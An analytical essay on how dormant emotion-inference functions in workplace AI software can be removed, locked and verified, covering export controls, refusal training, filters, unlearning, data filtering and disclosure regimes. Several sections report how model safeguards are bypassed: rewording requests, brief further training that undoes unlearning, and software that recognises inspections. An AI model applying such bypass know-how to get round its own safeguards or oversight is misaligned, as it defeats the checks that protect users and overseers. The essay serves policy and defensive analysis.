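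The European Commission followed with guidance in October 2024, *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2024/2659* (2024). The guidance does not bind exporters, as the law firm Hughes Hubbard notes in its summary, *EU Commission publishes new guidelines on scope of catch all controls*. The Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024), the text that the member states approved, has a short section on facial and emotion recognition.

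According to that section, these technologies have many other uses and do not automatically count as cyber-surveillance items. They could count if they can monitor or analyse stored video, but an exporter must still examine whether the software is specially designed for covert surveillance. "Specially designed" means that the product was developed mainly for covert surveillance, even if it has other possible uses. The industry group DIGITALEUROPE (2023) had asked for an explicit statement that the definition does not cover facial detection, which only finds faces in a picture, but the section does not include one.

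An office camera with a dormant emotion function would easily meet part of this definition. Under the guidelines, surveillance is covert if people do not notice it and so cannot avoid it or adjust their behaviour. Surveillance in a public place can also be covert under the guidelines if somebody uses the data for a purpose people do not know about. A manager who secretly turned on emotion inference in a security camera would be doing something very similar.

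The camera would still fall outside the definition, because its makers developed it mainly for security. The guidelines exclude ordinary video surveillance cameras, although a whole system that combines them with AI could qualify. They also exclude items for purely commercial uses, including quality services and user satisfaction, which are the usual reasons for buying call-centre software. They give tracking the location of employees who work off-site as an example of a commercial purpose.

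An exporter has a duty to notify only if it has positive knowledge of the buyer's intended misuse; the mere possibility is not enough. But it has to investigate the item, the buyer and the destination, so it cannot avoid knowledge by asking no questions. Warning signs include sales material that mentions covert surveillance, past misuse of a similar product, and a buyer with obvious links to a repressive foreign government.

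### Lawful customers

None of those warning signs would stop a sale to the Lisbon call centre. It is a lawful business with a good reason to buy software that analyses its customers' voices, and its manager may not think of analysing the staff until six months later. If the supplier were in Dublin, Article 5 would not apply anyway, because the sale would not leave the EU. Export control works best when officials can identify dangerous buyers in advance, but workplace emotion inference is a problem mainly because ordinary buyers can misuse it.

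Denying people the technology would not work either. The American rules were already difficult to maintain when a programmer in Sydney could undo them with a free download, and now the emotion models themselves are free. An employer that cannot unlock its supplier's function can install DeepFace instead. Export officials could also use a measurable limit, such as whether a key had more than 56 bits, but no similar number separates harmless emotion inference from the harmful kind.

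The rule on cryptographic activation is more useful, because it applies before anyone knows who will misuse the product. For the Lisbon software, it would require a separate key for each customer that wanted to analyse its own staff, which would give the supplier an occasion to ask why. A customer in the EU would have to give a permitted reason, such as safety or perhaps staff training. The supplier could no longer claim not to know whose voices the customer was analysing, and a regulator could ask to see which customers had received keys.

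Even if hobbyists could break a lock, as Fortify's users did, it might still deter most employers. Fortify's users wanted to protect their own messages, harmed nobody by doing so, and had little reason to fear punishment. A company that bypassed a lock to monitor its staff would risk a very large fine and would find it hard to claim it had acted by accident. The lock would not stop an employer who was confident that nobody would find out.

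The rule offers much less protection against the supplier, because it is based on the assumption that the manufacturer is trustworthy and the customer may not be. That assumption is reasonable when the manufacturer answers to the government that wrote the rule. With NameTag, people in view of the glasses had at least as much reason to worry about Meta as about its customers. A lock that only Meta could open would have stopped Buchodi's experiment, but Meta could still have switched the system on.

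A key also cannot control what a customer does after receiving it. Exporters ask buyers to declare in an end-use statement what they will do with a product, but a buyer can lie or change its mind. An employer could likewise get a key for staff training and later use the same results to decide whom to dismiss.

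## How well can a capability be removed or locked?

The maker of an ordinary app can remove emotion inference completely by leaving out the emotion model. A general-purpose model has no separate part for this that can be left out, and researchers have not found a reliable way to erase a skill from one after training. The table lists eight measures, from a promise not to use a function to a product that never contained it, roughly in order of how much work each takes to reverse.

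| Measure | What it takes to reverse | What lawful users lose |
|---|---|---|
| Contract term | Ignoring it | Any harmless use that the wording covers |
| Hidden menu or feature flag | Changing a setting | Little, if the supplier turns the function on when asked |
| Refusal training | Rewording the request, or brief further training | Some harmless answers |
| Output filter | Getting an answer past it, or deleting it | Harmless answers that resemble forbidden ones |
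| Keyed lock | Getting a key or breaking the lock | Time spent applying for a key |
| Unlearning | Further training, sometimes on unrelated material | Sometimes other skills |
| Leaving material out of training | Long training on that material, or supplying it with the request | Knowledge of neighbouring subjects |
| Separate build without the function | Installing or rebuilding the function | The function |

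The order depends partly on where the software runs. A customer can delete a filter on its own computers but not one on the supplier's server. The maker can reverse any of these measures fairly easily, because it has the source code and usually keeps earlier versions of its models.

### Contract terms, hidden menus and flags

A contract term leaves the software unchanged. It deters customers who read it and mean to comply, and it lets the supplier cut off those who break it. But a broad term, such as a ban on all emotion inference, also prohibits researchers from testing the function for racial bias.

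A hidden menu or feature flag adds a small obstacle, because a manager cannot choose an option that is not on the screen. But one wrong setting can remove that obstacle, as happened at Knight Capital when its programmers reused the old Power Peg flag.

Aircraft also carry software with functions switched off, and the industry has rules for it. The standard DO-178B, since replaced by DO-178C, distinguishes dead code from deactivated code, and an ISO/IEC document quotes the definitions. Dead code cannot run in the aircraft's configuration and is not tied to any requirement. Deactivated code is present by design, and it is either not meant to run, as with part of an older component, or runs only in certain configurations. An emotion function behind a flag would be deactivated code.

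DO-178B lets developers keep deactivated code, but their design documents must describe how they ensure that nobody can enable it in the target computer, according to the extract that Johnson reproduces in *Software Development*. A supplier of office software could write the same kind of description for an emotion function, though saying that the setting is off by default would hardly be adequate.

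Unused code needs attention partly because ordinary testing tends to miss it. NASA's software handbook explains that a mission has to verify only its own requirements, so its tests typically don't cover software that the mission does not need.

NASA's *Dead / Dormant Code and Safety Critical Software* also counts code as dormant if it runs but nothing uses the result. This definition is too lenient on a maker whose app generates emotion labels and then discards them, but it is useful for safety because code can do damage even when its output is unused.

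Such code destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket on 4 June 1996. Before launch, an alignment function worked out the orientation of the guidance platform. It served no purpose after lift-off but kept running for about 40 seconds. On earlier Ariane rockets, this extra running time had let engineers restart an interrupted countdown without waiting 45 minutes or more, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 prepared for launch differently and did not need the feature. According to *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Ariane 5 Inquiry Board, 1996), the project kept it "for commonality reasons", presumably because changing software that worked seemed unwise.

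Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than its predecessor, so one of the function's numbers exceeded 32,767, the largest its 16-bit format could hold. The error shut down the guidance unit. The backup, which ran the same software, had failed for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The rocket veered off course and broke up.

ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* first recommends switching off the alignment function immediately after lift-off, then gives a general rule that "no software function should run during flight unless it is needed". The rule covers only running code, so a function that is present but fully off would satisfy it. DeepFace's default settings would break it, because they run the emotion model without being asked.

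The engineers were partly right to be cautious, because removing code from a working program can introduce new mistakes. The maker therefore has to test the program again. Switching a function off is often the safer immediate step, and the maker can remove the code in a later release.

### Refusals and filters

Locking a capability in a general-purpose model requires a different method. The provider can train the model on examples of refusing to judge somebody's mood. The model learns to decline such requests, but it usually keeps the skill.

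*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to keep dangerous knowledge out of models, quotes an earlier finding that fine-tuning, meaning further training of a finished model, rarely changes what the model can do. Fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over the existing capabilities, and a little more training on a related task can bring them back. People who cannot retrain the model can still try rewording their requests. The paper concludes from its review of earlier research that users can reliably get models to do things that developers trained them not to do.

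Providers also differ in how much they train their models to refuse. The American and British governments tested Kimi K3, a model with publicly downloadable weights from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop cyberattacks. Knowing that a model has safeguards is therefore little help in judging whether they cover a particular skill.

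Lawful users lose some harmless answers when a model refuses requests. A model that declined every question about tone of voice could not add "angrily" to subtitles for deaf viewers. The provider could allow subtitles and forbid judgements about employees, but an employer could then get those judgements by asking for subtitles of a staff meeting.

An output filter is a separate program that checks the model's answer before the user sees it. Some systems also check the request. Retraining the model does not weaken the filter, and the provider can improve the filter without changing the model. O'Brien and colleagues think filters can greatly reduce the success of attempts to get around a model's safeguards, but are unlikely to stop all of them.

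A filter works best when the forbidden output has a fixed form. If an emotion classifier returns one of seven labels, a program can delete the label every time. Switching the classifier off would be better still. A general-purpose model can express the same judgement in many ways. It might write that a worker "sounds fed up", that her answers were short, or that she could use a break. A filter strict enough to catch the suggestion of a break would also block much ordinary advice to managers.

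### Keyed locks and Microsoft's withdrawal

A keyed lock, like those in the export rule on cryptographic activation, suits a product whose emotion model is a separate file. The supplier can encrypt the file so that the customer's computer cannot run the model without the key. A weaker lock leaves the model unencrypted and only checks for a licence before running it. A programmer can remove that check, much as Fortify removed the restriction on Netscape's browser.

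A supplier that runs the model on its own servers can stop answering requests for a capability. Microsoft did this with its Face service, which analysed pictures that customers sent to its cloud. On 21 June 2022, it announced that it would retire functions meant to infer emotional states, gender, age, smile, facial hair, hair and makeup. New customers had no access to these functions from that day, and existing customers had until 30 June 2023 to stop using them.

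Microsoft said it withdrew emotion inference because its review had raised questions about privacy and found no agreed definition of "emotions". The review also found that the link between expression and feeling did not generalise across uses, regions and demographic groups. The company also said that open access to predictions about sensitive traits could expose people to stereotyping, discrimination or unfair denial of services. The withdrawal came with a new 27-page version of the company's internal rules, the result of a process that had started two years earlier, according to Fortune (2022).

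Microsoft kept some of its face analysis features. Anyone could still use them to detect a face, its position, its landmarks or a pair of glasses. Recognising a person remained available under a kind of keyed lock, which required customers to apply and Microsoft to approve their intended use.

Microsoft also kept the retired functions for its own use. It said they could be valuable in controlled accessibility settings and that it would build them into applications such as Seeing AI, which describes the world to people with impaired sight. Those users therefore lost less than other lawful users, who lost even harmless functions. For example, an app that waited for everyone to smile before taking a picture would have needed a new supplier.

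The withdrawal therefore changed who could use the capability. Microsoft could reverse the change, but a customer cannot, because the model is on Microsoft's computers. Emotional AI's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"* points out that the announcement covered only the Azure Face services and open-ended access by outside programs. For other systems, Microsoft promised careful analysis, which the statement describes as a much weaker commitment.

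Even so, Microsoft's approach protects against misuse by customers much better than a contract term does. After June 2023, an employer could not misuse the Face service by changing a word in its request, as it still can with Amazon's Rekognition.

### Erasing a skill after training

Unlearning means altering a trained model to erase a skill or some knowledge. Circuit breaking, one of the best-performing unlearning methods, adds small sets of adjustable weights at several layers of the network. The developer trains these weights on harmless text and on text about the unwanted subject. The training keeps the network's internal activity the same for harmless text, but pushes it at right angles to its original direction for text about the unwanted subject. This is meant to scramble the processing of that subject and leave everything else intact.

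O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking on weapons-related biology knowledge, using questions that experts had designed as a harmless stand-in for the dangerous knowledge. The method worked well as long as nobody changed the model afterward, and it had only minor effects on general ability. But the protection quickly failed when the researchers trained the model further on unrelated encyclopedia text.

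This result matters for dormant capabilities because companies routinely train models further on their own documents. If an unlearned emotion skill behaved the same way, a company could unintentionally bring it back by training the model on documents about its products, and nobody would have a reason to check for it.

Deliberately restoring a skill does not take much training either. According to O'Brien and colleagues' review, someone with the weights can consistently undo existing protections within several hundred training steps, and often far fewer. A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a small batch of examples. Unlearning methods are also hard to evaluate and prone to major side effects, according to the review. A supplier can prevent customers from retraining the model as they like if it keeps the weights on its own servers, but not if it ships them.

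### Leaving material out of training

A developer can't always avoid the problem by leaving the unwanted skill out of training, because a model may learn it anyway, an effect that Song and Shmatikov (2019) called overlearning. In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, they trained networks for simple tasks, such as classifying faces as male or female, and examined the numbers each network computed just before its answer. A second, small network could often use those numbers to infer things that the first had not been trained to predict.

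They then tried to censor the extra information during training. The table shows three of their experiments with one censoring method.

| Task the network learned | What the second network inferred | Guessing | Without censoring | With censoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Race | 42.5% | 62.2% | 53.3% |
| Gender | Identity, among 500 people | 1.4% | 33.7% | 10.6% |
| Indoors or outdoors | Type of scene | 1.4% | 31.0% | 2.3% |

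In these three cases, censoring lowered accuracy on the original task by only one or two percentage points. In another experiment, on recognising people in photo albums, accuracy fell from 77 to 30 percent. Song and Shmatikov also trained a network to undo the censoring, which raised the success rate for inferring identity from 10.6 to 16.4 percent.

"Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes" concludes that overlearning, in which a network learns attributes its task doesn't call for, is intrinsic to some tasks and that censoring cannot prevent it. That is a fair reading of the results for faces. Networks trained only on faces of one race still revealed the race of other faces almost as well as networks trained on all of them, so leaving examples out did not help. The conclusion is too strong for the pictures of places, where a second network trained to recover the censored attribute did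 little better than guessing, even after an attempt to undo the censoring.

Overlearned features also make it easier to adapt a network to a new task. Song and Shmatikov adapted the gender networks to new tasks using a labelled dataset 2 percent the size of the original training set. The adapted networks were 4.7 percentage points better at recognising race, and 7 points better at recognising people, than networks trained from scratch on the same data. Censoring the networks' early layers could block this, but strong censoring there reduced accuracy on gender by up to 45 points.

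These experiments used small networks, and none involved emotions. They still explain why a supplier cannot prove that a face model lacks information about expressions by showing that it was trained without emotion labels.

Leaving material out of the training data works much better for specialised facts. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, using a list of keywords to flag documents that might concern dangerous areas of biology. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, about 8 percent of the main training text. A milder version used a classifier to put harmless documents back during the final stage of training. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

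The filtered models scored no better than chance on the harder version of the test. They also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (pieces of words) from the missing subject, more than ten times what earlier protections had withstood. Training on encyclopedia text did not bring the knowledge back. An attacker could train for longer, since the attack took only about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues think that good training material may be harder to get than computing power. The dataset they used and its tests had cost more than $200,000 to make.

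The one serious gap in filtering was that a filtered model could still use a passage containing the answer if the researchers put it in the prompt. Circuit breaking helped with this, and the two methods together resisted more attacks than either did alone. But both methods, even combined, failed when the researchers trained the model further and then asked it a question with the relevant passage attached. An attempt to teach the models false facts about the subject also failed, and often improved their scores.

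### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI tried to leave a broader skill, attacking software, out of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training. During that training, the model's ability to attack software rose steadily, although Moonshot had not set out to teach it. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced the increase to security material in the general training data and in the practice tasks that followed. Moonshot removed the material from both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

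Moonshot then compared the results on an in-house test of exploiting real, recently disclosed software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

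The cuts doubled the share of hacking tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. They also made it weaker than DeepSeek's open model, which it would otherwise have beaten. This fits Moonshot's aim of not extending what freely available models can do. But the cuts fell far short of removing the model's hacking skills. The released model still solved 81 percent of the tasks and kept more than four-fifths of the improvement over Kimi K3.

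Moonshot's filtering may have achieved less than O'Brien and colleagues' partly because it started later, when Kimi K3 had already finished its original training and could solve a third of the tasks. The skill is also different in kind. Understanding how programs work is much of what it takes to understand how they break, so programming material teaches some of the skill even if it never mentions attacks. Moonshot could not have removed all of that material and still sold a good programming model.

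### How far the results carry over to emotion inference

Removing emotion inference from a general-purpose model is probably more like removing hacking skills than removing biology knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training data works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the documents. Models that other researchers had trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to misuse than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues explain the difference by arguing that a general tendency, such as rudeness, does not depend on precise facts.

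Judging a mood does not depend on rare facts either. Novels, film scripts and ordinary conversations are full of people who frown, snap or go quiet, usually with some hint of what they feel. A filter that removed all of this would take out far more than 8 percent of the text. The model would also be worse at translating a letter of complaint or noticing that a user is in distress. None of these studies tried to remove emotion inference, so this is a prediction, but there is little reason to expect that it could be removed cleanly.

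O'Brien and colleagues point out that filtering training data can work like a keyed lock on a hosted service. The provider trains a model without the dangerous knowledge, stores that knowledge in a separate database, and opens the database only to trusted users. This approach would not help with emotion inference, because the user's photograph or recording supplies everything the model needs.

The effects of partial removal also depend on the capability. When a model loses some of its hacking skill, some attacks fail and their targets are better off. But a model that has become worse at reading moods can still label every worker, with more of the labels wrong, and those errors would not deter an employer looking for a pretext to dismiss somebody. For mood reading, a model that declines to answer is therefore safer than one that answers badly.

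Emotion inference differs from biology and hacking in two further ways. The data needed to restore the skill is much easier to find, because large collections of faces with emotion labels already exist. But most managers who might misuse emotion inference will not retrain a model. Research on biology and hacking has to assume a skilled and determined opponent, since a single success could do enormous damage. A refusal or filter that would not stop such an opponent may well stop a call-centre manager who makes a casual attempt.

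### A separate build without the function

The maker of a product with a narrow purpose can ship it without the emotion model and the code that calls it. Customers who have a lawful need for the function can get a different build. The main drawback is that the maker then has to test and update two builds.

Measurements of unused code suggest that much of the code in AI software can be left out. *The Hidden Bloat in Machine Learning Systems* (Zhang and Ali-Eldin, 2025) describes Negativa-ML, a tool that removes unused code from the software libraries on which AI models run. The tool runs a chosen task, such as classifying pictures, records which routines the task uses, and erases the others from the library files. In tests on ten tasks and four popular frameworks, it removed up to 72 percent of the code for ordinary processors and up to 75 percent for graphics processors, and the tasks produced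 the same output when run again.

Stripping the libraries also cut peak memory use by up to 75 percent and running time by up to 45 percent. An earlier study, *Machine Learning Systems are Bloated and Vulnerable* (2022), attributed between 66 and 99 percent of the known security weaknesses in packaged machine-learning systems to unneeded content. A maker therefore has commercial reasons to remove unused code even if nobody worries about emotion inference.

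These percentages do not measure how many dormant capabilities a product contains. More than 80 percent of the blocks of graphics code that Negativa-ML removed supported other chip models. One library carried versions for six chip designs, but a given computer needs only one. Removing the other five makes the file smaller but does not change what the product can do on that computer.

Stripping a library does not necessarily disable an emotion model either. Zhang and Ali-Eldin found that very different tasks relied on many of the same CPU routines. Age and emotion models both multiply large tables of numbers and differ mainly in their weights. To disable the emotion model, the maker has to leave out its weights and the code that downloads them. For DeepFace's emotion function, the weights are a single file.

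The stripped version also keeps only the features its maker used during the recording. If the maker never ran a legitimate but rarely used feature, the tool would remove that feature's routines too, and a customer might discover that it was missing months later. The maker would have to run every feature it wants to keep.

Even a separate build cannot fully remove a forbidden function that uses the same model as a permitted one. The supplier of the Lisbon call-centre software could delete everything labelled "staff analysis". But if the same voice model rates callers and workers, the model has to stay for as long as the call centre analyses its customers. A manager could then feed it a worker's voice instead of a caller's. To make that harder, the supplier could run the model on its own servers and accept sound only from the caller's side of a live call. Managers could then no longer get around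 the restriction by changing a setting, but they could still ring the call centre and play a recording of an employee.

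## How can buyers, workers and regulators check what is present and whether it is off?

A supplier that removes or locks an emotion function still has to convince its customers and their staff that it has done so. They need to know what the product contains, whether the function is off now, and who would find out if somebody switched it on. Evidence on one point may be useless for the others. For example, a complete list of the software in an office camera would show whether it included an emotion model, but not whether the model was running.

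### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a program's components, the components inside those, and so on. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, written by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) with agencies from 13 other countries, describes what to include. Each component should have a name, a producer, a version and a hash, a short code computed from the component's file. Even a tiny change to the file produces a different hash, so a buyer can check that the installed file is the one on the list.

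Companies mainly use SBOMs to deal with security flaws. When somebody finds a flaw in a library, a company can search its SBOMs for products that contain that library. A buyer could search for emotion-inference software in the same way and would find DeepFace in the age-estimation app.

A model without a well-known library around it would be easier to miss. CISA lets an SBOM's author leave out files that are not code, and the author could treat a model's weights as such a file. Authors may also withhold information if they say so, and buyers may then consider the list incomplete. A digital signature shows who wrote the list and that nobody has changed it since, but not that it is complete. To check for missing entries, CISA suggests tools that search the finished program for unlisted components.

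The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to include an SBOM in their technical documentation, though they do not have to publish it. An employer that wants to see one may therefore have to ask for it in the purchase contract.

A product that uses Amazon's Rekognition would be harder to assess from an ordinary SBOM, which would probably list only Amazon's general client library. That library also connects to hundreds of unrelated services. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) has proposed extra entries for AI products that would help: the outside services a system uses, the models in it with their hashes, and the datasets behind those models. A dataset of faces with emotion labels would be a strong clue that a model can infer emotions. The entries are voluntary, but a note by the law firm Morgan Lewis, *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026),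 suggests that they could help companies meet some of their duties under the AI Act.

### Why a list of components does not list abilities

In one of the G7 entries, the supplier describes each model's capabilities and known limitations. The examples in the guidance include intended applications and weaknesses but not functions that are switched off. A supplier could truthfully write that its voice model detects anger in callers without adding that the model works equally well on staff.

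Nobody could complete the entry for a general-purpose model, because the model is one component with one hash and its ability to judge moods is not listed separately. A buyer can test for that ability by playing the model recordings and asking how the speakers feel. If the model answers, it can infer emotions, though perhaps not accurately. The buyer learns little from a refusal, because refusal training usually leaves the ability in place.

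Buyers could still use the hash to share test results instead of each repeating the tests. If a researcher shows that one copy of a model can judge moods, every buyer whose SBOM lists the same hash knows that their copy can too. This does not work for a hosted model, because a customer cannot compute the hash of a file on someone else's server.

### Declaring that a function is present but unused

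An SBOM can cause false alarms, because a product may contain a flawed library without using the flawed part. Security specialists already have a format for declaring that such a flaw does not affect a product, called Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX). CISA's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022) gives the example of programs that used OpenSSL, an encryption library, only to generate random numbers. The Heartbleed flaw was in a different part of OpenSSL, so it did not affect them.

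In a VEX document, a supplier gives a product one of four statuses for each flaw: affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation. A supplier that chooses "not affected" can add one of five standard justifications. CISA has archived its 2022 document on these justifications, but they remain in use, for example as *VexJustificationType* in SPDX, a widely used SBOM format.

The table adapts the five justifications to emotion inference. It is an illustration, since VEX covers only security flaws.

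| VEX justification | Equivalent for an emotion function | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Component not present | The product has no face- or voice-analysis software | A plain security camera |
| Vulnerable code not present | The library is there, but the maker has cut out the emotion function | An age app with a stripped copy of DeepFace |
| Vulnerable code not in execute path | The function is there, but nothing in the product can call it | An age app that can request only age |
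| Vulnerable code cannot be controlled by adversary | A manager cannot turn the function on | Call-centre software that needs a key from the supplier |
| Inline mitigations already exist | The function runs, but a built-in block deletes the results | An age app that discards emotion labels |

A reliable block can make a security flaw harmless, but the last justification should not count for emotion inference, because a function that infers emotions and then discards the results is still in use.

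The supplier of the Lisbon call-centre software, which has staff analysis in an ordinary menu, could not use any of the five justifications, because the function is present and a manager can reach it. The supplier also could not call the menu setting a mitigation, because CISA accepts only protections that users cannot configure or disable.

VEX also assumes that the supplier is honest and the adversary is somebody else. A declaration about emotion inference would have to identify everyone who can activate the function, including the supplier. For the Lisbon software with a separate key for each customer, an invented declaration might contain these entries:

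- **Function:** estimates emotion from workers' voices
- **Status:** present, not in use
- **Justification:** the customer cannot activate it without a key
- **Who can activate it:** the supplier, by issuing a key or changing a setting on its servers
- **Data it would need:** the worker's side of each call, which the product already records
- **Valid for:** version 4.2, until the supplier issues a key or changes the setting

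The last entry matters because CISA expects a new SBOM only with each new version of a program. If a declaration were also updated only with new versions, it could become false as soon as the supplier changed a feature flag.

CISA describes each justification as an assertion that the reader may reject. Alrich (2023), who took part in the VEX working group, objects that three of the five justifications require the supplier to prove a negative. The other two depend on a component or piece of code being absent. The objection applies to emotion functions too. A buyer can search a program for an emotion model, but someone has to examine every route through the program to confirm that nothing can ever call it.

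### The hidden scenes in Grand Theft Auto

American video game publishers have had to disclose some dormant content since 2005. Rockstar Games had cut an unfinished sex game from *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* but left its code on the disc, along with unused images of nude women. The US Federal Trade Commission describes this history in its complaint, *In the Matter of Take-Two Interactive Software, Inc., and Rockstar Games, Inc.* (2006).

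The Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB), an industry body, had rated the game suitable for players aged 17 and over. Its published rules required publishers to disclose content that players could unlock with cheat codes, but did not mention content that players could reach only by modifying the game's code. Rockstar and its parent company, Take-Two, did not disclose the scenes.

In June 2005, two days after the PC version went on sale, an outside programmer released a program called Hot Coffee that unlocked the sex game. Console players found ways to reach it within weeks. In July, the ESRB changed the rating to adults only, and many national retailers stopped selling the game. The FTC reported that Take-Two put the cost of returned copies at $24.5 million.

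The ESRB then closed the gap in its rules. In a letter quoted in Game Developer's *ESRB Demands Publisher Audit For Hidden Game Content*, it told publishers that coding around a scene did not make it irrelevant to the rating. They had to remove the scene from the disc or, if that was not feasible, disclose it, and they had to check every game released since September 2004. According to the ESRB's *Ratings Process*, publishers of boxed games must still disclose locked content that could affect a rating. Incomplete disclosure can bring fines of up to $1 million, and testers may play a game after release to check.

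The FTC acted even though the ESRB's published rules had not required disclosure. It alleged that the companies deceived consumers by advertising the rating without revealing that the discs contained unrated content. They settled without a fine, as GameSpot's *FTC ends 'Hot Coffee' probe* reports, and agreed to set up a system to review all the content in their games before submitting them for rating. No court ruled on the FTC's argument.

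That argument depended on what the companies had told buyers. It would work well against a supplier that advertised a camera as free of emotion analysis but shipped it with a finished emotion function, and less well against one that never mentioned emotions. The ESRB's rule avoids this weakness because it depends on what is on the disc.

Publishers also had a commercial reason to follow the rule, because most major American retailers refused to sell unrated games. Large employers and public bodies could likewise refuse to buy workplace software unless the vendor declares its inactive functions. But a disclosure rule like this would work much better for finished functions, such as the scenes a publisher's artists made, than for the skills of a general-purpose model.

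### Auxiliary devices in cars

American car makers have to disclose auxiliary emission control devices, which include any software that uses a reading such as temperature or speed to activate, adjust, delay or deactivate part of a vehicle's emission controls. Some are legitimate, for example because they protect the engine from damage.

A manufacturer seeking approval for a vehicle must list every such device, state what it senses and controls, and justify it. If a device makes the emission controls less effective, the manufacturer must also explain why it is not a defeat device, which would be illegal. The rules, in eCFR's *General Compliance Provisions for Control of Air Pollution*, also let the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) demand technical descriptions and any information needed to show that no defeat device is present. Manufacturers must report changes when they bring them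 into production.

Volkswagen evaded these rules with software that detected emissions tests and turned the full controls on only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Researchers at West Virginia University, working with a non-governmental organisation, raised questions about the emissions. Volkswagen admitted this in September 2015, after regulators demanded an explanation, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. The company later agreed to plead guilty and pay $4.3 billion in penalties.

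Volkswagen hid its emissions-cheating software despite a duty to disclose it, and the official tests did not catch the software because it was written to recognise them. In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues found these defeat devices by analysing the engine computers' software itself. They examined about 900 versions and detected a potential defeat device in more than 400, spanning eight years. UC San Diego's *Researchers Find Computer Code that Volkswagen Used to Cheat Emissions Tests* explains that car makers switched on the cheating code by entering particular parameters.

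A dishonest supplier of emotion software could likewise keep a function off during an inspection and turn it on afterwards. The disclosure rule was still useful, because it required Volkswagen to account for the software and gave regulators the authority to demand answers. But regulators had no reason to ask until emissions were measured on the road, and emotion inference produces nothing like exhaust that an outsider could measure.

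### Everalbum's false claim

Everalbum said that face recognition in its photo app, Ever, was off unless users turned it on. The FTC alleged in January 2021 that this was false for most users.

In February 2017, Everalbum added a feature called Friends to the app, which grouped photographs by the faces in them, and turned it on for all mobile users. From May 2018, the company let users in Illinois, Texas, Washington and the European Union choose whether to have it on. Everyone else had it on automatically and could not turn it off until April 2019, although for the last nine months of that period Everalbum claimed that face recognition would run only if users activated it.

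The company also combined millions of faces from users' photographs with public datasets to develop face recognition technology, which it sold to businesses. JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, reports that the company sold it under the name Ever AI and later Paravision.

The settlement required Everalbum to delete the face embeddings of users who had not expressly consented, and any models or algorithms it had developed with users' photographs or videos. This is a stronger remedy than turning a feature off. If Everalbum had deleted only the photographs, it could have kept the models it had trained on them.

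Deleting models built from workers' data would do less against a supplier that falsely claimed an emotion function was off. Most such suppliers could train the function on public or purchased collections of faces and then run it on workers, so the deletion would leave the original model untouched. A regulator would have to order the supplier to delete its estimates about workers and to remove or lock the function.

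Users of Ever had a chance to notice the false claim because the app visibly sorted their photographs by face, but workers whose manager secretly monitors their emotions have no such chance.

### Inspecting code and watching traffic

Someone with a copy of the product can look for an emotion model, the code that calls it and the settings that control it. Code inspection exposed Meta's NameTag. Inspection works best for finished functions with recognisable names or files, and it can also show how much work it would take to activate a function.

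Inspection is much less useful for establishing that a function is off. The code may show that a flag controls whether the function runs, but the flag's value may be stored on the maker's server and differ between customers. An inspector can watch the program run, but a function might start only on certain dates or for certain accounts. A thorough search that finds no emotion function is good evidence that the copy inspected has none, and somewhat weaker evidence about the next update.

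Traffic monitoring records what a device sends over the network. It can reveal that a camera uploads pictures when its supplier claims it analyses them locally. It may also reveal that a device fetches a model file or contacts an emotion-analysis service. But most devices encrypt their traffic, so the observer usually sees only the destination, the time and the amount of data. With Rekognition, the observer cannot see whether a request asks for emotions, because that part of the message is encrypted. An employer that controls the computer can often decrypt the computer's traffic, but its workers usually cannot.

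Network traffic may not reveal an emotion model. The model may produce no traffic if it runs on the device, and normal-looking traffic if it runs on the maker's servers. The Lisbon call centre, for example, already sends call recordings to the supplier for legitimate analysis. The supplier could also run an emotion model on those recordings and store the results without changing the call centre's network traffic.

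Customers can use attestation to check what software a remote server is running. A chip in the server measures the software as it starts and signs the measurement, and the customer's device compares this with a list of approved versions before it sends any data. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute, which works this way, for some of its AI features in 2024, and publishes the server software so that researchers can inspect it. A call-centre supplier could do the same. The customer would still have to trust the chip and the people who inspected the software. Attestation would also identify a general-purpose model without showing what it could do.

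### Activation logs

Spot checks are a poor way to catch brief misuse. Suppose a manager turns on staff analysis for five of the 250 working days in a year, and an auditor looks at the setting on *k* days chosen at random. The chance that the auditor catches the manager is

1 − C(245, *k*) / C(250, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* days from *n*. With four checks a year, the chance is about 8 percent. With 12, it is about 22 percent.

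A log of every activation would let an auditor review a whole year in one visit. It should show who turned the function on, when and how, including any changes the supplier made. From December 2027, the AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, and employers will generally have to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

The manager who misuses a function may also be able to edit the log. The supplier can make this detectable by giving each entry a hash that depends on the one before:

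hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)

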